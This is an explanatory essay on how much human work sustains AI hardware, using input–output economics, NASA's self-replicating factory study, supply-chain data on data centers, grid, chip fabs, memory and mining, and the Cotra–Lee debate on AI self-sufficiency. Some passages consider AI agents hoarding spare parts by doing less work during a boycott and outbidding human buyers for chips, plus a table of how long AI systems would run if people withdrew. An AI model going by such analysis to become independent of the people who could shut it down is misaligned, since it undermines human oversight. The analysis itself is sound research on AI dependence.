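An agent's long-term survival therefore depends on whether somebody keeps replacing its hardware. In the three-firm example, the power firm needs solar panels, the panel factory needs machines and electricity, and the machine maker needs electricity. People may work at any point in this loop, so even a power plant with no staff can depend on them. Economists can trace such loops through a whole economy, and space engineers have a similar method for factories that build copies of themselves.

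### A table of inputs

In the 1940s the economist Wassily Leontief estimated tables of what each American industry uses up to make one unit of its output. Such tables are the basis of input–output analysis. The table below describes an economy with two products.

| Used up | To make one machine | To make one unit of power |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Power | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Human work (hours) | 0.1 | 0 |

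The first figure means that making ten machines wears out three. Nobody works at the power plant, which runs entirely on machines.

Suppose this economy makes one machine and one unit of power. It uses up 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 machines and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 units of power, so half of each is left to sell or use for expansion. The economy can reproduce itself as long as people keep supplying the human work.

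David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a general test for this in 1949. With two products, the Hawkins–Simon condition requires that making a machine directly uses up less than one machine, and that

(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.1) − 0.2 × 0.4 > 0.

Each bracket is the share of one product that remains after its own industry has used some, and the last term is what the industries use from each other. The result is 0.63 − 0.08 = 0.55, so the economy passes the test, and economists call it viable. *The elastic origins of tail asymmetry* (2021) explains that an economy that fails the test cannot meet any positive final demand, however it arranges production.

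If building a machine took 3.5 units of power instead of 0.4, the result would be −0.07. Generating that much power would wear out about 0.78 machines, on top of the 0.3 used directly, so building each new machine would use up 1.08 machines.

For larger economies, *May's Instability in Large Economies* (Moran and Bouchaud, 2019) cites Hawkins and Simon's plain-language version of their condition, that every group of industries must supply more than it needs itself. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives an equivalent test, that the table's largest eigenvalue must be below 1. In the example, this eigenvalue is 0.5, which is the share of output the economy used up when it made equal amounts of both products.

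### Adding up the hours

The total human work in a product is the work done directly on it plus the work in everything used up to make it. Call the totals v₁ for a machine and v₂ for a unit of power:

v₁ = 0.1 + 0.3v₁ + 0.4v₂

v₂ = 0 + 0.2v₁ + 0.1v₂

The solution is about 0.164 hours of human work per machine and 0.036 hours per unit of power. Power needs human work indirectly, because producing it wears out machines that people help to make.

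For any number of products, the formula is

v = l(I − A)⁻¹

- v is the list of total hours per unit of each product.
- l is the list of direct hours, here 0.1 and 0.
- A is the table of inputs without the row for human work.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and does the job of the number 1.
- The exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing.

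Moran and Bouchaud explain that the inverse adds up supply chains of every length. A machine takes 0.1 hours of direct work, 0.03 hours of work on its inputs, 0.017 hours on the inputs to those inputs, and 0.008 hours at the next step. Because the economy is viable, the sum converges, in this case to 0.164 hours.

A barely viable economy needs much more human work in total than the hours worked directly. With 3 units of power per machine, the Hawkins–Simon figure falls to 0.03 and the total rises to 3 hours per machine, although the direct work is still 0.1 hours. Most of the machines then wear out making other machines.

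Real industries show the same gap between direct and total work. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries*, $1 million of final demand for American oil and gas supports 0.72 jobs in extraction and 2.72 among suppliers, so counting only extraction workers would miss most of the jobs. The same demand for crops supports 6.96 direct jobs and 5.18 among suppliers.

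The formula also leaves out the work that sustains the workers, such as growing their food and treating their illnesses. *Feasible Sets and the Transformation of Values* (2026) adds a table of what people consume for each hour they work. If sustaining one hour of work takes 0.4 hours of other people's work, the total per machine rises to 0.164/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.27 hours. An AI economy that still needed some human technicians would therefore also need farmers and doctors, even if it never dealt with them.

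### Basic goods

In 1960 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa used the term *basic* for a good that goes, directly or indirectly, into the production of every good. Machines and power are basic in the example. If the economy also sold garden statues, they would not be basic, because they are not used to make machines or power.

If people carve statues by hand, only the statues depend on human work, and an AI economy could stop making them. But if human work is needed to make a basic good, one used directly or indirectly to make every other good, then everything in the economy depends on human work. In a fully automated economy, computers would control every plant, so chips would be a basic good. If making chips required people, then power plants, mines and robot workshops would depend on people too, even if nobody worked in them.

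An economy is closed in production only if the total human work behind every product it needs to maintain itself is zero. Reducing the direct work on a machine from 0.1 hours to 0.001 would cut both totals by 99%, but neither would reach zero.

The total still matters because it determines how many people the economy has to attract. At 0.164 hours of human work each, replacing 100,000 machines a year takes 16,400 hours, or about nine full-time workers. Nine people would be much easier to hire than nine thousand, and a government would find it much harder to make sure that nobody took the jobs. If nobody did, though, the machines would eventually wear out and not be replaced.

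### Cheap inputs that nothing can replace

Nine workers would account for a tiny share of such an economy's costs, but the economy could still depend heavily on them. A cost share measures only what is spent on an input while it is available. The effect of losing that input depends on whether anything else can do its job.

Economists measure how easily producers can swap one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if they must use inputs in fixed proportions and rises as swapping becomes easier. Suppose an input makes up 1% of costs and the supply of everything else stays the same. The table gives output as a percentage of its normal level.

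| Supply of the input | Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | Some substitution (elasticity 1) | Easy substitution (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

The middle column is the easiest to misread. Losing 99% of the input reduces the economy's output by less than a twentieth, but losing the last 1% stops production. A shortage of skilled technicians might therefore do little harm, and people could wrongly conclude that an economy can manage with none.

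Leontief's tables assume that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, which is too strict. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the steel industry, which buys from restaurants, presumably to run canteens and entertain clients. If the proportions were fixed, closing the restaurants would stop steel production. Common models with uniform substitution are too loose, because they allow a steelworks to replace iron with energy or even restaurant meals.

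Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts rate whether production in each of 55 industries could continue for two months without each input. Their model fixes the ratio of input to output only for inputs the analysts considered critical. When the ratio was fixed for every input, severe shocks made nearly the whole simulated economy collapse. In May 2020, an early version of the model predicted that the British economy would be 21.5% smaller in the second quarter than before the pandemic. The official estimate was later 22.1%.

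However, two months is a short time. A steelworks can run that long without management consultants, and perhaps without new recruits or a major furnace overhaul, but it will eventually need both recruits and an overhaul. More inputs would therefore be critical for an economy that people have cut off permanently.

Growth can also turn a minor input into a serious constraint. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work: a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or the value of an extra unit of it grows without limit. Human repair work might be 1% of costs today because there are plenty of technicians for the existing machines. If there were a thousand times as many machines but no more technicians, the technicians could charge far more, or the machines would stand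 idle.

### How long spare parts last

Stocks delay a stoppage that would otherwise be immediate. If a firm has S spare parts and uses u of them a month, it can carry on as before for S/u months after its supplier cuts it off.

Suppose the compute firm has 10,000 servers, 1% of them fail each month, and it has 500 spares. It uses 100 spares a month, so its capacity stays the same for five months. After that it loses 1% of its remaining servers each month and takes almost six more years to fall to half its capacity. If the power firm has a single large transformer and no spare, one failure could shut down all three firms on the first day.

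A busier economy uses up its stocks sooner. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) describes an earlier version of Pichler and colleagues' model, in which the computing industry eventually produced less when customers' demand held up than when it fell. The higher demand made the industry use up its stock of electronics faster, and the difference appeared after 11 time steps. AI agents that expected a boycott could make their spares last longer by doing less work.

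Even a huge stockpile does not last long in a growing economy. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes machines that would make 95% to 99% of each copy of themselves from an asteroid and the rest from supplies brought on a single spacecraft, which would be enough for 3,000 copies. If the number of machines doubled each round, starting from one, the supplies would run out during the twelfth round. Twice the supplies would last only one round longer.

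### A factory that builds itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara considered how a 100-ton factory on the Moon could make copies of itself. Its report, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), calls the central problem *closure*, which means making everything the factory itself needs. It has several parts:

- *Parts closure*: can the factory make every component of its own machines?
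- *Matter closure*: can it obtain and process all the materials?
- *Energy closure*: can it generate enough power in the right form?
- *Information closure*: can it direct the whole process?

Besides being able to make each item, the factory has to make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

Filling one gap tends to open others. If the factory can't make ball bearings, the designers can add a machine that makes them, but that machine has parts of its own. NASA's test is whether making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. With an average of 0.5 new parts, a design that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). At 0.9 it ends up with 10,000, and at 1 or more the list never ends. This test resembles the Hawkins–Simon condition, but it counts the parts that the designers have to add rather than how much of each product the economy uses up.

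NASA cites earlier studies that estimated closure of 90% to 96% by mass for certain kinds of manufacturing in space. Engineers call the other 4% to 10% "vitamins", after the nutrients that the body needs in small amounts but can't make. These estimates are less impressive than they sound because the factories in those studies made other products, not copies of themselves, and the vitamins included light items that are hard to make, such as electronics and precision instruments. A percentage of mass helps engineers work out what to launch from Earth, but it doesn't show how much human work went into the imported items.

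Any such figure also depends on what counts as a raw material. NASA's team imagined a robot that could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes the basic difficulty as a trade-off in which a system that starts from simpler inputs has to be more complex itself. A robot workshop that assembles robots from purchased motors and chips may have a high closure score and still be far from independent.

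### The last few per cent

NASA calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. In every case it considered, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough to supply more than 90% of the factory's materials. Supplying all of them took 45 kilograms for a factory built from 18 chemical elements and 2,984 kilograms for one that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry. Most of the extra soil was processed to get rare elements, so a factory can come closer to supplying all its own materials by doing without them.

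Chips are a harder problem because the equipment that makes them is much heavier and more complex than the chips. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. By importing a few ounces of chips, a lunar factory avoids building and maintaining tons of machinery. For the same reason, *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would make much of each copy of itself from local material but bring the copies' circuitry and optical parts from Earth.

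Importing chips becomes less practical as a factory grows. If chips are 1% of the mass, 100 tons of new machines need one ton of chips, and 100,000 tons need a thousand. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) concludes that within a few decades a fast-growing lunar industry couldn't afford to bring even its chips from Earth. The paper proposes starting with about 12 tons of equipment and importing electronics until the industry can make its own. This plan assumes that robots will learn to build lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as easily as people do, but that is the human work that is hardest to remove.

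Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure is possible. Together, American factories make every kind of machine found in American factories, so a large enough set of machines can reproduce itself. This shows that every part can be made, but people worked in those factories. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating even if people control it. That is true by their definition, but under the definition of closure in production used here, operating the machines still counts as human work.

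As an example of closure of information, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without human direction. But a virus relies on a computer that people built and power, so it is weak evidence about running a factory. Capable AI agents are much better evidence, since they can already plan and supervise long tasks. However, an agent that can identify a failed bearing still needs a replacement and a person or robot to fit it.

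### What the figures leave out

The hours of human work in a table show what people do now, but not whether machines could do it instead. A factory may employ people because they are cheaper than robots or because no robot can do the job, and the two cases look the same in the table. Researchers could distinguish them by adapting Pichler and colleagues' survey to ask experts whether each plant could keep running for two months, or ten years, without each kind of worker.

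The tables also describe technology at a single moment. An economy that lost access to a part might redesign its machines to avoid it, and Moran and Bouchaud find that enough substitution can make an unviable economy viable. But technical progress also makes production depend on a wider range of inputs, and Moran and Bouchaud argue that this pushes an economy closer to the limit of viability unless productivity rises too. A simpler set of machines might therefore be easier to keep running without people, even if it did less.

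Broad categories can hide a crucial input. In a table of 55 industries, for example, electronics is a single entry that covers both cheap resistors and advanced processors. Official tables also tend to record new machines as investment, separately from the materials a factory uses up, so analysts have to add equipment wear themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* covers only domestic employment, so it leaves out a foreign miner or chip engineer whose work an American data center needs.

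Tacit knowledge, the skills people can't fully put into words, is even harder to count. A technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, but a table records only the hours the technician works. If only three people in the world know how to restart a certain furnace, they may spend just a few hours a year doing it. NASA's team expected that even a highly automated lunar factory might need a few people on site for unforeseen problems. Average hours give little idea of how often they would be needed or how much would depend on them.

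Public order hardly appears in the tables. IMPLAN, a company that sells input–output models, treats government administration as part of final demand, not as an input to industries. The police who deter thieves from a server hall therefore add nothing to the measured human work in its computing time. Protecting the hall would count as human work only if its operator hired guards.

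## Which parts of the power and chip supply do people run?

People still work at every stage of the power and chip supply, from mines to data centers. If the people at one stage stopped working, an AI model might lose power within hours or keep running for years, depending on which stage it was.

### Data centers

The largest AI data centers can use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers, and that Colossus 2, the largest in September, had about 946. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

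Software handles most minute-to-minute operations. It adjusts the cooling, switches to batteries and generators when the grid fails, and moves work off faulty machines. People replace failed parts, repair pumps and electrical switches, and test the generators.

Hardware fails often in a large cluster. *AIReSim* (2026) cites Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models, which counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on a job using about 16,000 chips. Hardware problems caused roughly 78% of the unplanned interruptions. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Software restarted the job almost every time, but restarting a job doesn't repair a broken chip.

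Larger clusters have more parts that can fail. *MCCL* (2026) considers 100,000 network links that each last five years (43,800 hours) on average. One of them would fail about every 43,800/100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would have a failure about every half hour.

Hardware failures matter less to an agent than to a training job. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so one failed part can halt the whole job. A finished model runs on a much smaller group of chips, so a failure usually stops one copy while the others keep running. How fast the total stock of working machines shrinks without repairs matters more to the agent than any single failure.

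*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many failures needed vendor repairs. If every failure permanently removed a machine, half the machines would be gone after about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher. Some machines would work again after a restart, which would slow the decline, but one failed pump or switchboard can stop hundreds of healthy servers at once.

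Automation has so far sped up the steps around a repair more than the repair itself. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automation cut the time to bring a faulty machine back into service from 55.5 hours to about 5. The lower figure assumes a replacement is immediately available, whereas real repairs had to wait for outside technicians. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) proposes software that predicts which chips will fail, so that operators can inspect or replace them before they interrupt work. Technicians would still be needed, though the software would make them more efficient.

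Technicians are becoming harder to hire. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. The survey also asked what operators would let a properly trained AI system do:

- 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms.
- 31% would let it control equipment, for example by adjusting cooling within set limits.
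- 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

These answers measure trust, so AI systems may already be able to do more than operators allow. Uptime Institute (2026), which also ran the survey, describes new tools that can act directly through a data center's control systems while staff watch. It warns that staff who only watch may lose the skill to diagnose faults. People could then lose the ability to run a data center themselves before AI can fully take over.

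*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) identifies human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten outages. A data hall with no staff might therefore have fewer outages than usual at first. Most halls also have backup power equipment. In the survey, 44% of operators typically install a complete second set and another 40% install one spare unit. A well-built hall could probably run for weeks with nobody inside, until faults used up the backups.

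The survey found that operators replace servers after about 41 months, partly because newer servers are better, so that figure doesn't show how long the old ones could have lasted.

### The grid

Power plants have to match demand second by second. Automatic controls make the small adjustments, and protective switches disconnect a damaged line faster than a person could. Human operators decide which plants will run tomorrow, direct repairs, and choose who loses power in an emergency. When a winter storm froze power plants in Texas in February 2021, operators cut power to millions of homes to save the rest of the grid. Its manager later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks.

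Grid operators depend on software too. In August 2003, the alarm system at an Ohio utility failed, and its operators didn't realise that power lines were failing after sagging into trees. About 50 million people lost power. Better software might have prevented the blackout, and so might crews trimming more of the trees near the lines.

Power plants differ in how many people they need and how long they can run without deliveries. A large modern gas plant may have only a few dozen employees, but it usually needs a continuous supply of gas from a pipeline. A nuclear plant typically has several hundred employees and refuels every 18 to 24 months. Many hydroelectric dams and solar farms have nobody on site, but crews visit to maintain them.

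If everyone left the grid's control rooms on a mild day, the grid might keep running for hours or even days. Without repair crews, it would be unlikely to survive a major storm, because no automatic system can put a fallen line back up. Over 100,000 people in the United States build and repair power lines.

Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, often last for decades, but factories build large ones to order and workers still wind many of the coils by hand. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, according to Power Magazine, American buyers waited 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

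The main American response is already to import more transformers. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* cites an estimate that imports supply 80% of the country's large high-voltage units. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk write that data center developers also buy second-hand equipment or use suppliers with no track record in the industry, and think this has contributed to several failures.

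### Could a data center make its own power?

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest proposed AI sites plan campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power.

A campus with on-site gas turbines would not need the grid's control rooms and power lines, but it would still need the people who run gas wells and pipelines. Turbines also need regular inspections and a major overhaul after roughly five or six years of continuous running. A few companies make most of the large turbines and their specialised parts.

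Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel. New Carlisle's computers and cooling might need about 1,244 megawatts at peak, which is 1,037 megawatts for the computers multiplied by the 1.2 overhead factor that Epoch AI normally assumes for Amazon. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the site would need about 5,000 megawatts of panels, or ten million 500-watt panels. Supplying the site through 14 hours of darkness and weak sun would take about 17,400 megawatt-hours of batteries, and cloudy weeks would require more.

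Such a system would decline slowly. If one panel in a thousand failed each year, the site would lose 10,000 panels but only 0.1% of its power. Inverters, which convert the panels' current into the form the grid uses, tend to last 10 to 15 years, and large batteries last about as long or somewhat longer. The power supply could therefore outlast the servers, provided that somebody fixed the occasional fault that affected the whole site. A campus like this could run from day to day without human power workers, but it would still depend on the people who make panels, batteries and chips.

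Nobody yet knows how reliable large on-site plants will be. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk raise particular doubts about plants run by data center owners rather than power companies.

### The machines that print chips

A chip factory, or fab, can keep making an existing design without its designers, so replacing worn-out chips doesn't require design work. Making the chips without people is much harder.

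A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns.

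ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of its lenses and mirrors. ASML warns that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long. ASML also reports that engineers with the right skills are scarce and rarely available from other industries, which suggests that much of what they know is hard to write down.

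ASML's machines last a long time if technicians maintain them. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But an EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the tin gradually contaminates a mirror that technicians have to replace. If servicing stopped, fabs would probably stop making advanced chips within months.

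Governments already restrict this supply. ASML needs a licence to export EUV machines, and American rules limit the support Americans can give to China's most advanced fabs. Yet Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, because they can still buy many older machines. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon also make older types. An AI economy without EUV machines could use older kinds of chip, but it would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work.

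### People in an automated factory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, has some of the most automated factories anywhere. Overhead carriers move wafers between machines, and AI helps decide which batch goes where. Even so, TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists more than 90,000 employees.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped (12-inch equivalent) | 12.9 million | 15.0 million | +16% |
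| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Professionals, including engineers | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| All employees | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

TSMC shipped about 14% more wafers per technician in 2025 than the year before. Automation may explain part of this increase, but so may a recovery in demand that kept the machines busier. TSMC's professional staff grew five times as fast as its technician staff. Some of the professionals were preparing new factories and processes, so not all of this growth was needed to keep existing fabs running.

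Assuming each employee worked 1,800 hours a year, TSMC used about 11 hours of its own staff's time per wafer. A wafer can hold dozens of large AI chips, so that is well under an hour per chip. Production may still be impossible without this small amount of labor. The figure leaves out suppliers' workers, and advanced wafers probably take longer than the average.

TSMC's most advanced production is mainly in Taiwan. So are all seven of the advanced packaging plants it lists, which join processors and memory into a single unit. Its first fab in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and it expects the second to follow in the second half of 2027. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive described capacity as "very tight", according to Manufacturing Dive.

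### The memory shortage of 2026

An AI processor needs memory to feed it data. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all advanced memory, and they now prioritize AI customers. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) attributes shortages across several industries to AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside the processor.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by only about 4%, so the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Some of that may reflect a shift towards more expensive types, but basic memory also became much more expensive. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the price of one common chip had more than doubled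 in a year.

A very large price rise thus brought very little extra supply, because memory fabs take years to build and equip. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, forecasts that supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028.

In the meantime, buyers compete for a limited supply. *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) describes manufacturers signing long contracts to secure supplies. Rich AI agents could do the same and outbid laptop makers, but until somebody built more fabs, their money would mostly divert chips from other buyers and add few new ones.

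The shortage shows how little spare capacity memory makers have, although it comes from rising demand and so isn't direct evidence of what would happen if memory workers stopped work. If even one of the three companies were lost, no one else could replace its output, which would limit how many AI servers anyone could build, however many processors TSMC made.

### Helium, quartz and photoresist

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and keep air out of sensitive equipment. In late February 2026, Iranian strikes shut down the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* describes Ras Laffan as one of only two plants that could produce helium pure enough for chips, and reports that the shutdown removed about 30% of the world's supply. After another attack in March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that shortages would begin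 within weeks.

Few countries produce helium, according to official American figures in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production*. The United States produced 81 million cubic metres in 2025 and Qatar 63 million, together 78% of the total for the seven countries listed.

The damage to chipmaking seems to have been limited. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted in April that production would not suffer severely, and DRAM shipments in the third quarter were still slightly higher than a year before. Chipmakers can draw on stocks, recycle some of their helium and outbid users such as balloon sellers. They might have coped less well if both large producers had stopped.

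The supply of very pure quartz is even more concentrated. Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles before they form it into wafers, and most of the purest quartz comes from mines run by two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies' operations in September 2024, but they began to recover within weeks. No serious chip shortage followed, which again suggests that stocks can cover a short interruption.

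Japanese companies make most of the photoresist for advanced chips. When Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean chipmakers found other sources and kept production going. But they could still buy from human suppliers elsewhere, whereas an AI economy that everyone refused to supply would have to make the materials itself. TSMC already spreads its risk for less specialised materials, listing five suppliers each of lithography materials, gases and polishing supplies.

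### Driverless trucks and hand tools

Some mining work is highly automated, and some has barely changed in a century. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto moves iron ore on driverless trucks and trains, which people supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still maintain the vehicles, set explosives and repair the track.

Tantalum, a metal used in electronic capacitors, comes largely from central Africa. Many miners there dig the ore with picks and shovels and sell it through a chain of small traders. In some countries, machines dig it. The work there remains manual mainly because labour is cheap and many of the deposits are small and scattered, so it is much weaker evidence of what machines can't do than a lithography engineer's work is.

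### Few suppliers, many workers

A few organisations could cut off the supply of advanced chips, most clearly ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and the three memory makers. The governments of the countries where they operate could order them to do so. A cut-off would stop growth long before it affected AI systems that were already running, because their servers would keep working until they failed.

A single grid operator can disconnect a data center in minutes, but line workers, plant operators, drivers and gas workers all help keep power flowing. No company or union could withdraw all of their work at once. By one widely cited World Bank estimate, about 45 million people worldwide also mine by hand or with simple tools, and most of them don't know where their minerals end up.

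An AI economy would have trouble escaping its dependence on either a single company like ASML or millions of scattered workers. Copying an EUV machine is extremely difficult, but doing it once would remove ASML's power to refuse. Replacing the workers would mean solving many easier problems in thousands of different places. The two kinds of dependence also overlap, because ASML's machines depend on 5,100 suppliers and on those suppliers' own suppliers.

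The table gives rough estimates of when AI systems already running would lose capacity if people stopped working at one layer but kept working at the others.

| Layer | What people do | Time until a stoppage would be felt | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server halls | Replace parts; repair cooling and electrical equipment | Weeks for the first serious losses; one to three years to lose half the servers | Spare parts; copies of the model at other sites |
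| Grid control and power plants | Schedule and run plants; manage emergencies | Hours to days | On-site gas, or solar panels and batteries |
| Gas supply | Run wells, pipelines and pumping stations | Hours to weeks | Stored diesel for a few days; other power sources |
| Lines and transformers | Repair lines, trim trees, build transformers | The next major storm or transformer failure | Backup lines, spare transformers, on-site power |
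| Processors, memory and packaging | Maintain fabs; solve production problems | One to several years, as spare servers run out | Older chips; smaller models |
| Lithography machines | Build and service the machines | Months for advanced fabs; years for data centers | Older machines, at a cost in power and speed |
| Gases, quartz and chemicals | Extract, purify and deliver them | Weeks to months for fabs; years for data centers | Stocks, recycling, other producers |
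| Mines | Blast, dig, maintain vehicles, sort ore | Months for factories; years for data centers | Stocks, recycled metal, other deposits |

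## When could AI systems maintain their own hardware?

If people stopped working at every layer at once, AI systems could last only by doing all the work themselves. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed the ability to do this as a milestone for forecasters. She calls a population of AI systems *self-sufficient* if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical base, the industries that supply that base, and the robots that build and maintain it.

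This is slightly more demanding than closure in production. An economy that replaced every worn-out machine but never added one would be closed in production but could not grow for long. Cotra expects AI systems to begin by fitting more copies onto the chips they have. After that, they would need new quartz mines, chip factories and power plants.

Self-sufficiency depends on where people have put AI to work as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI systems could run any power plant through robots, but power companies still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the systems would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed, and it might fail within hours or days.

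Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

### Ten years or fifty

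Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2026. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

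Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Around 2020 he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches around a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed their spread. He thinks that going from a humanoid prototype that matches a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years, and he doesn't think anyone has that prototype yet.

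Cotra expects AI to speed up its own development first. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds for any industry:

| Threshold | What would happen if people stopped working in the industry |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would collapse, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the AI systems stopped |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems might learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Reaching adequacy in AI production, which is close to bare self-sufficiency, would then mostly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Lee doubts that this building and deployment would happen quickly.

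### Minds or bodies?

Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good control, as self-driving cars did. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A robot can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Other sensors might make up for this, as laser and radar do in self-driving cars.

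Having a person steer a robot is a good way to tell whether its body or its control keeps it from doing a job. If the person can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough and the control is lacking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses evidence of this kind. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.

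These cases show that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude hand. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. But remote manipulators are expensive tools for special jobs, so they are weak evidence that a robot could service a chip factory every day for years.

### How long a robot lasts

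Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Lee worries about a robot whose elbow motor wears out after one week. By then it would have done 168 hours of work, worth $5,040.

The answer to Minevich's (2026) question, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, could therefore depend largely on how long the robot lasts. Excluding electricity and repairs, a $30,000 robot costs $2 an hour if it runs nonstop for about 20 months and $35 an hour if it runs nonstop for five weeks.

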